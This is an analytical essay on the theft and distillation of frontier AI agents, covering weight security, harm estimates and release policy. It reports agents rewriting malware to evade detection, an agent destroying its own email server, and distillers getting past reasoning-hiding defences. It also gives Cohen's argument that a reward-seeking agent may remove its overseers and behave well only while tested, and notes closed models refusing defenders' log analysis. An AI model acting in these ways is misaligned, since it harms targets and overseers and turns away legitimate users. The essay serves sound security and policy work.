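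But DeepSeek's users received only 20 to 22 tokens per second. Chips produce the most text when they serve many slow conversations together, so speeding up each one reduces the total. The conversations were also short, averaging about 5,000 tokens of earlier text in memory for each new token. An agent halfway through a long task may need 100,000 or more, which leaves room for fewer agents on each chip. A frontier model may also be several times larger than V3. The last row of the table is a guess that allows for these differences.

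| Case | Tokens per second per chip | Tokens per second per agent | Agents on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original illustration | 1,000 | 50 | 20,000 |
| DeepSeek's service in 2025 | 1,070 | 21 | 51,000 |
| Larger model on long tasks (a guess) | 200 | 50 | 4,000 |

The guess may be too low for the newest hardware. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. So each unit of computing supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. While an agent waits for a program to finish, other agents can also use its chips.

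Even 4,000 agents would be a large workforce. Each can work 168 hours a week, so together they would work as many hours as 16,800 people on a 40-hour week. If an hour of an agent's work were worth only a tenth as much as an hour of a trained hacker's, they would still do the work of about 1,700 people, compared with the 100 in RAND's routine state operation. At $2 per chip per hour, the chips would cost $17.5 million a year, or about $4,400 per agent.

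On the same assumptions, a gang with 32 chips could run about 130 agents for around $560,000 a year. A group that makes millions from extortion can afford that, which is why the finished agent is worth much more to a gang than the means to train one.

These numbers overstate the gain because people still have to choose targets, read what the agents bring back and decide what to do with it. If one person can supervise 20 agents, a team of 100 people can use only 2,000 of the 4,000 agents. An agency with few analysts might benefit more from stealing less information.

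### How well do agents work without help in 2026?

The value of these copies depends on how much each can do alone. In February, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) stated that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier.

That fits with the 50% success rate on two-hour tasks at the time, if an agent has a roughly constant chance of going wrong in each minute of work. Its success rate would then be 84% on half-hour tasks (0.5^¼) and only 6% on eight-hour tasks (0.5⁴). A 6% success rate is too low to rely on with one agent, but it may be good enough for a thief with thousands of copies, because the chance that at least one of 40 attempts succeeds is about 92%. This assumes that the attempts fail for different reasons, that the thief can recognise a success, and that the failures don't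 alert the victim. The last assumption is plausible for finding a flaw in software on the thief's own machines, but much less so for breaking into a guarded network.

Later models are considerably stronger, especially at hacking. Anthropic's April system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. The company gave this as its main reason for not releasing the model generally. Finding and exploiting zero-days used to require scarce specialists, so a state that stole such a model would gain some of the skills it most struggles to recruit.

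Attackers already use weaker agents to help malicious software evade detection. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, which the company links to Russian espionage, that used Claude agents to check whether security products had detected its malicious software. If the products had detected it, the agents rewrote and rebuilt the software until nothing did. The group's members stepped in mostly to improve the instructions. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

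Criminals worked in much the same way. A suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, stole more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours. Agents did nearly all the work. In another case, attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

Anthropic may go a little too far in concluding that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between state-backed groups and individuals. The company picked the most notable cases, which show what agents can achieve but not how often they fail, and people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. But none of these cyberattacks used Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's strongest models, and Anthropic could cut the attackers off when it found them. With the stolen weights of either model, they would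 have had a better agent, and Anthropic could not have stopped them from using it by closing their accounts.

OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face in July, which gives some idea of what stronger agents can do. Hugging Face called the attack "different from anything we had handled before", according to Scientific American. Despite the agents' speed, Hugging Face detected and investigated the attack, relying on AI to do so.

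Agents still make strange mistakes. In Bau Lab's tests, an agent running on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 destroyed its own email server to protect a secret, but it consistently refused malicious instructions hidden in its input, across more than 14 variations. A thief with 4,000 agents would have to expect a few of them to delete the stolen files, attack the wrong target or expose the operation, and could find out which ones only by watching them.

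## Can others obtain the same abilities without stealing weights?

Stealing an agent's weights adds harm only if the thief couldn't have got the same abilities another way. A state without the weights can train its own model on the agent's answers, download the best open-weight agent, or steal the methods used to make the agent and build one itself.

### How distillation passes on an agent's skills

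Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. To pass on an agent's skills, they need transcripts of whole tasks, which record the request, every command the teacher gave, what came back and, ideally, the reasoning in between. Training then adjusts the student's weights to make this number as small as possible:

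loss = −Σ log p(the teacher's next action | the transcript so far)

Here p is the probability the student assigns to what the teacher did, and the sum runs over every step. In reinforcement learning, a model may get only one score at the end of a long attempt, and a model new to the task fails nearly every time, so it has little to learn from. In distillation, the student gets an example to copy at every step. If the teacher's first repair broke something and the teacher undid it, the student can also learn to undo a bad repair.

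Copying works less well on long tasks. One mistake can put the student in a situation that none of the transcripts cover, and it may not be able to recover. If the chance of a mistake it can't recover from is 1% per step, the student finishes a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. At 0.1%, it finishes 61% of the time. So a distiller has good reason to add some reinforcement learning afterwards. The teacher can also write practice tasks and grade answers for this training, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes Chinese developers using Claude in both ways.

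### The US advisory of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US government's cybersecurity agency) accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these companies extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, starting no later than late 2024 and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

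According to the agencies, DeepSeek sought "agentic functions", reasoning, legal work and writing; StepFun sought coding and agentic functions; and Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax all sought software engineering. Software engineering is the main use of today's agents.

The agencies also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been available for only a few weeks when government institutes tested Kimi K3 in July. If the agencies are right, even brief access to a frontier agent was useful.

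The advisory is detailed, but it presents little evidence, and some of the details don't fit together. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. The data could have gone into a later version of V3, but in that case the agencies' dates are imprecise.

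China rejected the accusations the next day. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, attributed the country's progress to technological self-reliance. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. In July, the ministry had said that many US companies distil Chinese models.

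That would answer an objection to distillation itself, but the agencies accept that distillation is legitimate. They object to companies evading access restrictions and breaking the terms of use. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, points out that the foreign ministry didn't address any of the allegations about particular companies. As of September 10, none of the companies was publicly known to have rebutted them either.

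### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic published its own counts in February and in its September threat report. It has an interest in the matter because it sells the models and supports limits on chip exports to China.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
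| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | Not named | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count, but it ran a reseller through a shell company |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count, but it bought transcripts from data vendors |

The table doesn't show how fast distillation is growing, because the periods differ and Anthropic may have become better at spotting it. Five of these companies also appear in the US advisory, but that is weaker confirmation if the agencies relied on Anthropic's data. OpenAI has provided some separate support. According to Just Security, it told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

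Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. It targeted agent tasks, software engineering and other long tasks, and Anthropic says the transcripts helped train three versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Distillers also adapt quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's earlier campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

### How well do the defences work?

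Anthropic uses classifiers to detect distillation, bans the accounts responsible and asks suspicious customers to prove their identity. But distillers work through resellers and large numbers of false accounts, and they replace the accounts Anthropic bans. Whether they can obtain the same abilities therefore depends a lot on how useful the transcripts are to them.

Two defences make the transcripts less useful for training a student model by changing the text that customers see. Claude's reasoning appears only as a summary. When Claude writes a passage of 50 to 500 tokens between tool calls, such as an explanation of why it distrusts a passing test, a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, rewrites it as a shorter paraphrase. The student still sees the commands, but less of the thinking behind them.

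To test these defences, Anthropic fine-tuned base models on transcripts from its own service. According to ai.rud.is, the defences clearly reduced how much these models improved on tests of agentic coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass them, and some distillers have got Claude to reveal reasoning it was supposed to withhold. As of mid-July, only Fable 5 had both defences.

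The number of transcripts an attacker can collect is also a problem. Anthropic's definition of a successful attack requires roughly 10,000 transcripts and a real improvement on high-risk agent tests. If each agent transcript takes 100 exchanges, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would make about 1.5 million transcripts. A defence that ruined 99% of them would still leave about 15,000.

Blocking a subject entirely seems to work better, at least for the developer that does it. Z.ai tried to distil Fable 5's hacking skills and gave up because the cybersecurity safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's best model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. So strong safeguards at one company may only lead distillers to use another company's models.

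Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use. But Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5. Early Anthropic data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, indicated that more than 95% of Fable sessions never switched to the weaker model. So outside the blocked subjects, a distiller can learn from much the same agent as Mythos 5. The distilled model doesn't inherit Claude's safeguards. Anthropic also found that such a model can help with dangerous biology or hacking even if the transcripts contain little about either, because general reasoning carries over.

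A distilled model is still not a full copy, as Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, noted in an April memo, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He also argued that the copies' abilities may not hold up as defences improve, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). That seems right for a company that depends mostly on distillation, but less so for one that also does its own research and reinforcement learning.

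### How far behind are open-weight agents?

A criminal group that can neither steal nor distil a frontier agent can still download an open-weight model. The usual measure of how far these models lag behind closed ones is the number of months an open-weight model takes to match a closed model's score. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. That index isn't specific to agents, and the models have changed a lot since then.

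The July 2026 tests of Kimi K3 by the UK and US institutes are more recent and more relevant, though they measured the gap in tasks, not months. Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack but scored zero on the tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine. Anthropic had reported in April that Mythos Preview could exploit flaws in major browsers, so Kimi K3 was at least roughly three months behind on this skill, or five counting from February, when Anthropic's staff got the model. These figures are minimums because nobody knows when an open-weight model will catch up.

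So the lag depends heavily on the skill. ai.rud.is's author considers Z.ai's GLM 5.3 as capable as Mythos 5, but that is an opinion and not a measurement. Several problems also make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are:

- Public comparisons usually leave out models that developers keep to themselves, such as Anthropic's Model 2, and a thief inside the company could take those too.
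- A company that distils coding transcripts may do well on coding benchmarks and worse on unfamiliar work.
- Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. A test that used either company's service could have partly measured Claude, so testers need to run the downloaded weights themselves.

"Some months" is probably fair for ordinary agent work. For the hardest hacking, the lag may well be longer.

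### Why know-how is harder to contain than a file

A rival with enough chips might prefer to steal the leader's methods rather than its weights. RAND calls these methods algorithmic insights, meaning new techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They could include a better way of rewarding an agent halfway through a task, or the knowledge that a popular approach fails at large scale.

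RAND's 2026 framework lists 44 ways to obtain insights. It also defines five insight security levels, based on the same five grades of attacker as its levels for weights. The first two levels are ordinary good practice. The third adds formal rules for classifying information, a programme against insider threats, separated networks and checks on suppliers. The top two could require shielded buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communications. The insight levels supplement the weight levels, so a company might protect its weights at level 4 and its insights only at level 2.

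Weights can stay on a few guarded servers, but insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. Participants in RAND's study rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for every level of attacker, including amateurs, because an employee may reveal something at a conference or over dinner.

RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, meaning each person learns only what their own work requires. Suppose each person who knows a technique has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of a leak that year is 63% if 1,000 people know it, but about 5% if only 50 do. But researchers make progress by borrowing each other's ideas, and RAND expects the conflict between security and productivity to be worse for insights than for weights.

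Stolen training insights can also stay valuable longer than a stolen model, because they improve whatever the thief trains next. RAND cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, which reduces it to roughly a third each year. If agent training improved at that rate, stealing a year's worth of methods would let a rival do $30 million of training for about $10 million. That assumption is very uncertain, because the data end before most agent training began. The two kinds of theft also overlap, because a thief can infer some of the training methods from the weights.

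Some know-how spreads without spying. Zvi notes that Anthropic acknowledges in its August risk report that its internal research reaches others. Anthropic's products can also help rivals. Alibaba used Claude to build practice environments for reinforcement learning and to work on new model designs.

### How much does a theft add?

If a thief would have had an equally good agent before long anyway, the harm from stealing one is limited. As a rough formula:

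added harm = h × L

Here L is how many months sooner the thief gets the agent, and h is how much more harm per month the thief can do with it than with the best alternative. If open-weight models catch up after six months, the stolen copy adds extra harm only during those six months.

This is a good argument against treating every theft as a permanent disaster, but the limit is weaker than it looks. A state that stays inside a developer's network can keep up by taking each new model as it appears. The early months may also be the worst, because defenders haven't yet fixed the flaws the new model can find. And some harm lasts, since an intelligence service that copies a ministry's archive in March still has it when everyone else catches up in September.

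The same evidence also supports the opposite conclusion, that securing the weights isn't enough. Each task an agent completes for a customer produces a transcript that other developers can train on. Alibaba collected 151 million exchanges without access to Anthropic's weights. A developer could secure its weights perfectly and still lose much of its lead through its public service. Keeping the agent from the public, as Anthropic does with Mythos, prevents most of this copying, but the developer then gives up most of the agent's sales.

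Distillation and theft are still very different losses. A distiller needs a capable model of its own, skilled engineers and many queries to the developer's model, and ends up with only a partial copy. The developer can also see some of those queries and disrupt them. A thief with the weights gets the whole agent at once, possibly without the developer noticing.

Better defences against distillation can also make theft more tempting, as Anthropic expects, and the formula helps explain why. If they lengthen a leader's advantage from four months to ten, a stolen copy gives the thief a head start two and a half times as long. A developer that stops distillation would then need stronger weight security.

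## Is training an agent under weak security the same as releasing it?

Training an agent under weak security can come close to releasing it, but usually does less harm, because a state that steals the weights has good reasons to keep them to itself. The main exception is an agent so useful to one state that it hardly matters whether anyone else has it.

### The argument that training amounts to releasing

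People who equate training an agent under weak security with releasing it argue that deployment limits don't stop the most dangerous users. A developer restricts a dangerous agent because of what a few capable, hostile groups could do with it. The most capable of these are states, which can steal the weights and run the agent without the limits, and nobody can take the copy back. The argument doesn't depend on a theft giving everyone the model. On this view, the decision that matters is whether to train the agent, and the developer makes it before choosing who may use the agent.

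In *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that unless developers can secure the weights, "we're just building AGI for the CCP". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party.) He also quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who said he assumed that China was already downloading all American AI research and code every night.

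Aschenbrenner thought the theft of GPT-4 would have mattered little. He worried about later systems that could do AI research themselves. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 is much closer to such a system than GPT-4 was.

### A simple model of the harm

The claim is easier to test with a formula for the expected harm of each choice:

train and restrict: D + p × [(1 − q) × S + q × R]

release openly: R

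Here p is the chance that a state steals the weights, and q is the chance that its copy then spreads to others. S is the harm if one state holds the agent, R is the harm of open release, and D is the harm that remains when people use the agent under the developer's limits. The formula treats a copy that spreads as an open release, which is a little pessimistic, since a thief might sell it to only one or two buyers.

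Suppose R is 100 and D is 5. The two cases below are illustrative, and none of the numbers is an estimate.

In the milder case, p is 0.6, q is 0.2 and S is 40. The expected harm is 5 + 0.6 × (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 100) = 36.2, or just over a third of the harm of releasing the agent. In the harsher case, p is 0.9, q is 0.5 and S is 90. The expected harm is then 5 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 100) = 90.5, which is close to the harm of releasing the agent.

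The table starts from the milder case and changes one input at a time.

| Case | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| Milder case | 36.2 |
| A more likely theft (p = 0.9) | 51.8 |
| A copy more likely to spread (q = 0.5) | 47.0 |
| A more harmful thief (S = 90) | 60.2 |
| All three changes (the harsher case) | 90.5 |
| Open release | 100 |

No single change brings the total near 100. Making theft certain (p = 1) raises the milder case only to 57. Training is equivalent to release only if theft is nearly certain and either the copy spreads or the thief alone can do about as much harm as everyone could together.

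### How much is known about each input

The chance of theft, p, is probably substantial if a state makes a serious effort, since today's developers don't claim they could stop one. It also depends on how long the agent stays worth stealing. A 5% monthly chance of theft compounds to 26% over six months and 71% over two years. A theft adds little harm once open-weight models have caught up with the agent, so p should cover only the months before then.

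More than one state may try to steal the weights. If three states each have an independent 40% chance of success, there is a 78% chance that at least one gets them and a 35% chance that two or more do. The formula assumes only one thief, so it understates this risk in the developer's favour.

The chance of spread, q, is the hardest to estimate. Intelligence agencies guard their tools closely but sometimes lose them. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency. A month later, the WannaCry ransomware used one of them to lock computers in hospitals and companies around the world. An agent's weights, at several terabytes, are harder to steal than a hacking tool, and few people could run them. But a thief who used the agent in several agencies would have to keep copies in many places, and would then have the same security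 problem as the developer.

The harm one state could do, S, depends heavily on the kind of danger. In a Lawfare interview, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, pointed out that help with biological weapons is very risky if rogue actors get it but less interesting to a superpower. For biology, S may therefore be far below R. For espionage, a state is the most dangerous user, so S is closer to R.

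S could be highest for an agent that automates AI research. Such an agent needs many chips to be useful, which a large state has and most of the public doesn't. In Aschenbrenner's worst scenario, a rival steals an automated researcher just as AI starts to improve itself quickly. He argues that a lead of one or two years would leave time for safety work, but a lead of a month or two would leave almost none.

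Developers can measure D better than any other term in the formula, because they see blocked requests and banned accounts. R is partly a guess, since the open-weight agents released so far have lagged on the hardest hacking tasks.

### Why one secretive state is not everyone

A state that steals an agent would lose much of its advantage by sharing it, because rivals would study the copy and targets would learn what to defend against. So it will probably keep the weights in a few guarded places and choose its targets carefully, whereas open release also gives the agent to extortion gangs and lone attackers who don't care about keeping it secret or which targets they hit.

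A state may also be more careful about losing control of the agent. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* argues that even in an arms race, states and AI companies would have the money and motivation to take some basic precautions. But Aschenbrenner thinks China might skip every precaution in a race to superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything). Both views may be right for different periods, since a state has no reason to hurry while it is using an agent for spying, but does have one if it thinks it is about to lose a race.

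Theft also takes time, because the thief has to break in, copy the weights, set up the hardware and learn what the agent can do. With open release, attackers can start the same day.

Finally, other states can threaten to retaliate. Hendrycks wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. In a commentary on it, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025), he argues that powerful nations can deter each other but can't reliably deter non-state groups. He therefore considers it much more important to protect weights from terrorists and insiders than from superpowers.

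*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) is mostly about a more drastic kind of deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that could give its owner lasting dominance. The paper defends this idea against its critics, but readers raised serious objections. A country that launches nuclear weapons can be sure of retaliation, but a country that hides its AI project underground may expect to escape sabotage. Nobody may know when a project has become dangerous enough to attack, and cyberattacks rarely disable anything for more than a few weeks.

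Ordinary deterrence alone reduces S somewhat, because a state that used a stolen agent to shut down another country's power grid would risk a military response. But states don't go to war over stolen emails, and a state would probably use the agent for quiet espionage first.

### How a theft could be worse than a release

When a developer releases an agent openly, software companies know that attackers have it, and they can download it themselves to find and fix flaws in their own code. After a secret theft, only the thief has an unrestricted agent, and the targets may not know that they need to fix their flaws quickly.

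Defenders can have trouble getting help from AI models even when they know about an attack. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The closed models refused because of security concerns, so Hugging Face used open models that it could run itself. Safeguards that keep an agent from helping attackers can also keep it from helping their victims, while someone who steals the agent's weights can remove those safeguards.

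Under the formula, training an agent under weak security can be worse than releasing it if S is greater than R. If one state's secret copy would do 120 units of harm and the other inputs stay as in the harsher case, the total is 104, slightly worse than open release. S could exceed R if defenders benefit so much from open access that they cancel out most of the harm other attackers do.

I doubt this is common, because a restricted release can also equip defenders before most attackers have anything comparable.

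### Project Glasswing

The best example of such a release is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on April 7, 2026. The company gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

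Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the problem. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The maintainers fixed the flaws in these three examples before Anthropic described them. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash of the details, which would let it prove later what it had known.

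By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Restricting access gave these organisations a head start they needed. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and fixing flaws rather than finding them. An agent can search code around the clock, but a volunteer who maintains a small open-source project still has to read each report and check that the repair doesn't break anything. If attackers and defenders had received Mythos Preview on the same day, the attackers could have used each flaw as soon as they found it.

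That speed matters more than it used to. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the time between discovering a flaw and confirming a way to exploit it at 10 hours, down from 9.7 months in 2022.

A theft would have taken away some of this head start. Suppose, as an illustration, that the partners knew of 10,000 flaws at launch and fixed 1,500 a month. A thief who stole the weights on launch day could have looked for all 10,000, while one who stole them four months later would have had 4,000 left to look for. Each repair protects against the thief, so the project would have been useful even after a theft. But the partners would have been racing an attacker they didn't know about, and could easily have fixed the wrong flaws first.

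A thief might not need the weights, because the list of unfixed flaws is far smaller and an attacker who had it would know exactly where to look.

The restriction also kept out many defenders. About 200 organisations had access after the June expansion, while Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. In October, it expanded its verification programme to three levels of access for security professionals. Each expansion helps more defenders, but also adds people whose accounts or computers an attacker could take over. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the unauthorised group that reached Mythos Preview through a contractor did so on the day Glasswing launched.

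Simon Willison, an independent software developer, explained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that Anthropic restricted the model to give the software industry time to prepare. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. So the head start was always temporary, and a theft would mainly have shortened it.

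### Those who would not build such agents

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes banning developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and strictly controlling the resources needed to build them. Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell also co-wrote the paper.

Their main concern is losing control. If an agent's goal is to maximise its reward, and people may withhold that reward, the agent has a strong incentive to get those people out of the way. Testing probably wouldn't reveal this in a very capable agent. As Michael Cohen explained on the Center for AI Policy Podcast, an agent that recognises a test has every reason to behave well until the test is over.

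Cohen would define these agents in law and use rough measures, such as the amount of computing used in training, to decide which ones are too capable. He would exempt systems that only imitate people and relax the rules once scientists know how to make the agents safe. He accepts that the rules would also cover some harmless systems.

Theft strengthens the case for such a ban, but it also exposes a gap in Cohen's condition for lifting it. If researchers learned to build an agent that always obeys its operator, that might solve the problem of control, but the agent would obey a thief just as reliably. Anyone worried about theft would want the ban to last until developers could also protect the weights.

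The usual objection to a ban is that other countries would build the agents anyway. Cohen proposes either restricting those countries' access to the necessary resources or signing treaties with them and verifying compliance. Neither would be easy, but a ban in one country would do much less without one of these measures.

### Those who want state-proof security first

Others would accept powerful agents if developers could protect them from states. According to AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks AI companies' safety plans, SL3 or SL4 is very inadequate for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. If a rival can steal such a model immediately, the developer can't spend much time on safety without falling behind. The blog says companies don't need SL5 yet but should prepare to switch to it quickly.

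*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) sets a similar condition, recommending security against theft by both people and AI systems if rapid autonomous improvement to catastrophic capabilities becomes possible. This condition is easier to justify than requiring SL5 for every agent, because it requires the most expensive security only where S is likely to be highest.

Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, points out that secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build. Aschenbrenner expects that developers who start too late will have to either train the agent and hand it to China, or wait for the security and perhaps lose their lead. A rule of training only when secure would therefore stop a company that needs state-proof security today from training for several years.

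Aschenbrenner's answer is a rule that applies to every American developer. If they all slow down by 10%, the country keeps most of its lead, whereas a theft could wipe it out. This is a good argument, but it assumes that the security works.

*Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that better security could make a race worse, because winning is worth less and losing is less frightening when the loser can steal the winner's model. The post presents this as one plausible effect, not as a claim that security is harmful overall. I don't find the effect very convincing for companies. A developer that sells an agent keeps its customers after a silent theft, so the risk of theft gives it little reason to slow down. A government that fears permanent defeat might react differently.

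### Those who would restrict the agent and improve security over time

Anthropic's practice is closest to this position. It trains powerful agents, limits who can use them and tries to improve its security as it goes. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes a stricter version, in which companies would list all their internal models and give extra protection to any that are riskier than their best public one. These would include models without safeguards and models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. Even the minimum protection would be roughly enough to stop a routine state operation, which would be a big improvement on current security.

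This approach makes sense because a company can protect one dangerous model before it can protect everything, and researchers don't have to move into an isolated building immediately. But it relies on security improving faster than the agents become worth stealing, and so far the agents have improved faster than security.

Keeping an agent inside the company isn't enough either, since that lowers D but not S.

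Restricting customers is easiest to defend in the milder case, where most of the possible harm comes from people who couldn't steal the weights. It does little in the harsher case, where even perfect restrictions would reduce the total possible harm only from 90.5 to 85.5.

### Those who would release the weights

Some supporters of open release share Aschenbrenner's premise but reach the opposite conclusion. In July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that America's adversaries are great at espionage and that stealing a model is relatively easy. According to Slashdot's *Open Source AI Better for US as China Will Steal Tech Anyway*, he thought closed models would therefore fail to keep the technology from China and would mainly disadvantage allies and smaller organisations.

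In August 2026, as Meta released a small open-weight model for running agents on a personal computer, Zuckerberg published an essay again calling for AI to be widely shared. Fortune (2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. Aguirre wants governments to pause advanced AI development and encourage controllable tools instead.

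Much of the industry is on Zuckerberg's side. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a July 24, 2026 letter that Microsoft organised and 235 companies signed, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. The letter warns that closed models "can be breached". The text Microsoft (2026) published also acknowledges that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The signatories respond that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Several signatories sell the chips or cloud services that run open models, so they would also profit from wider use of those models.

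Defenders do need good models, as Hugging Face found. But Zuckerberg's argument from theft works only if a theft is nearly certain and does about as much harm as a release. If a state would steal the weights and keep them to itself, releasing them gives the same agent to every criminal group as well. A release also gives attackers and defenders the agent at the same time, which helps attackers as long as flaws are quicker to find than to fix.

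A developer could restrict an agent at first and publish its weights later, once defenders had fixed the worst flaws and competitors had similar models. This would keep much of the benefit of openness. The delay works better against hacking than against biological threats, because software companies can repair a program in days, while a new vaccine takes much longer.

### What if rivals train the agent anyway?

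Not training an agent avoids the risk that someone will steal it but gives up whatever good it would have done. Without Mythos Preview, the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD might have remained until someone, perhaps an attacker, found it with another company's model.

Let G be the good the agent does, including the attacks it helps prevent, in the same units as the harm. Training the agent is better than not training it if G is above 36.2 in the milder case or 90.5 in the harsher one. Theft can also reduce G, because a head start helps defenders less when an attacker has the same agent.

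If a rival will have an equally good agent in six months, a theft adds less harm, but the developer's agent also gives defenders a shorter advantage. So "they'll build it anyway" is a weaker argument for training than it sounds. It is strongest if the rival would release its agent carelessly and the developer would use the six months to fix things.

The rival's schedule may also depend on the developer's decision, because a leading agent shows competitors what is possible, gives them answers to distil and puts pressure on them to catch up. A developer that trains an agent because it expects its rivals to train one may therefore be part of the reason they do.

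A developer could compromise by skipping only the agent training, which would probably delay a capable state by months. That delay would help most if developers in other countries also held back, or if defenders could use the time with tools they already had. If neither were true, the developer would have given up its best defensive tool for little benefit.

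## Do current rules tie the training of agents to security?

Current rules tie the training of agents to security only loosely. None of the main company policies or laws in the US and Europe requires a developer to have protection against theft by states in place before it trains an agent. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, came closest, but the company has since weakened the link.

A rule can require security before training, before the developer's own staff use the model, or only before release. A rule that requires security only before release would not have covered Claude Mythos Preview's weights during training or six weeks of internal use.

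Rules based on test results have a similar problem. Nobody can measure what a model can do until it exists, so a rule that requires security once a model shows a certain capability takes effect after there is something to steal. To avoid this, a developer has to keep testing during training, or predict the test results and secure the model in advance.

### Anthropic's 2023 pledge

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) separated the risks of using a powerful model from the risks of merely possessing one, including theft. Its "containment measures" addressed the risks of possession and determined when the company could train a model or continue training it. Anthropic promised to pause if its ability to build models outpaced its ability to meet its own safety rules.

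Under this policy, autonomy alone could trigger the stricter ASL-3 measures. A model qualified if it succeeded half the time on tasks that tested early skills for copying itself and surviving without human help, or if someone could bring it to that level with extra training and tools costing less than 1% as much as the original training. A developer therefore couldn't have avoided the rule by leaving out a cheap final stage of agent training, which makes sense if a thief could add that stage.

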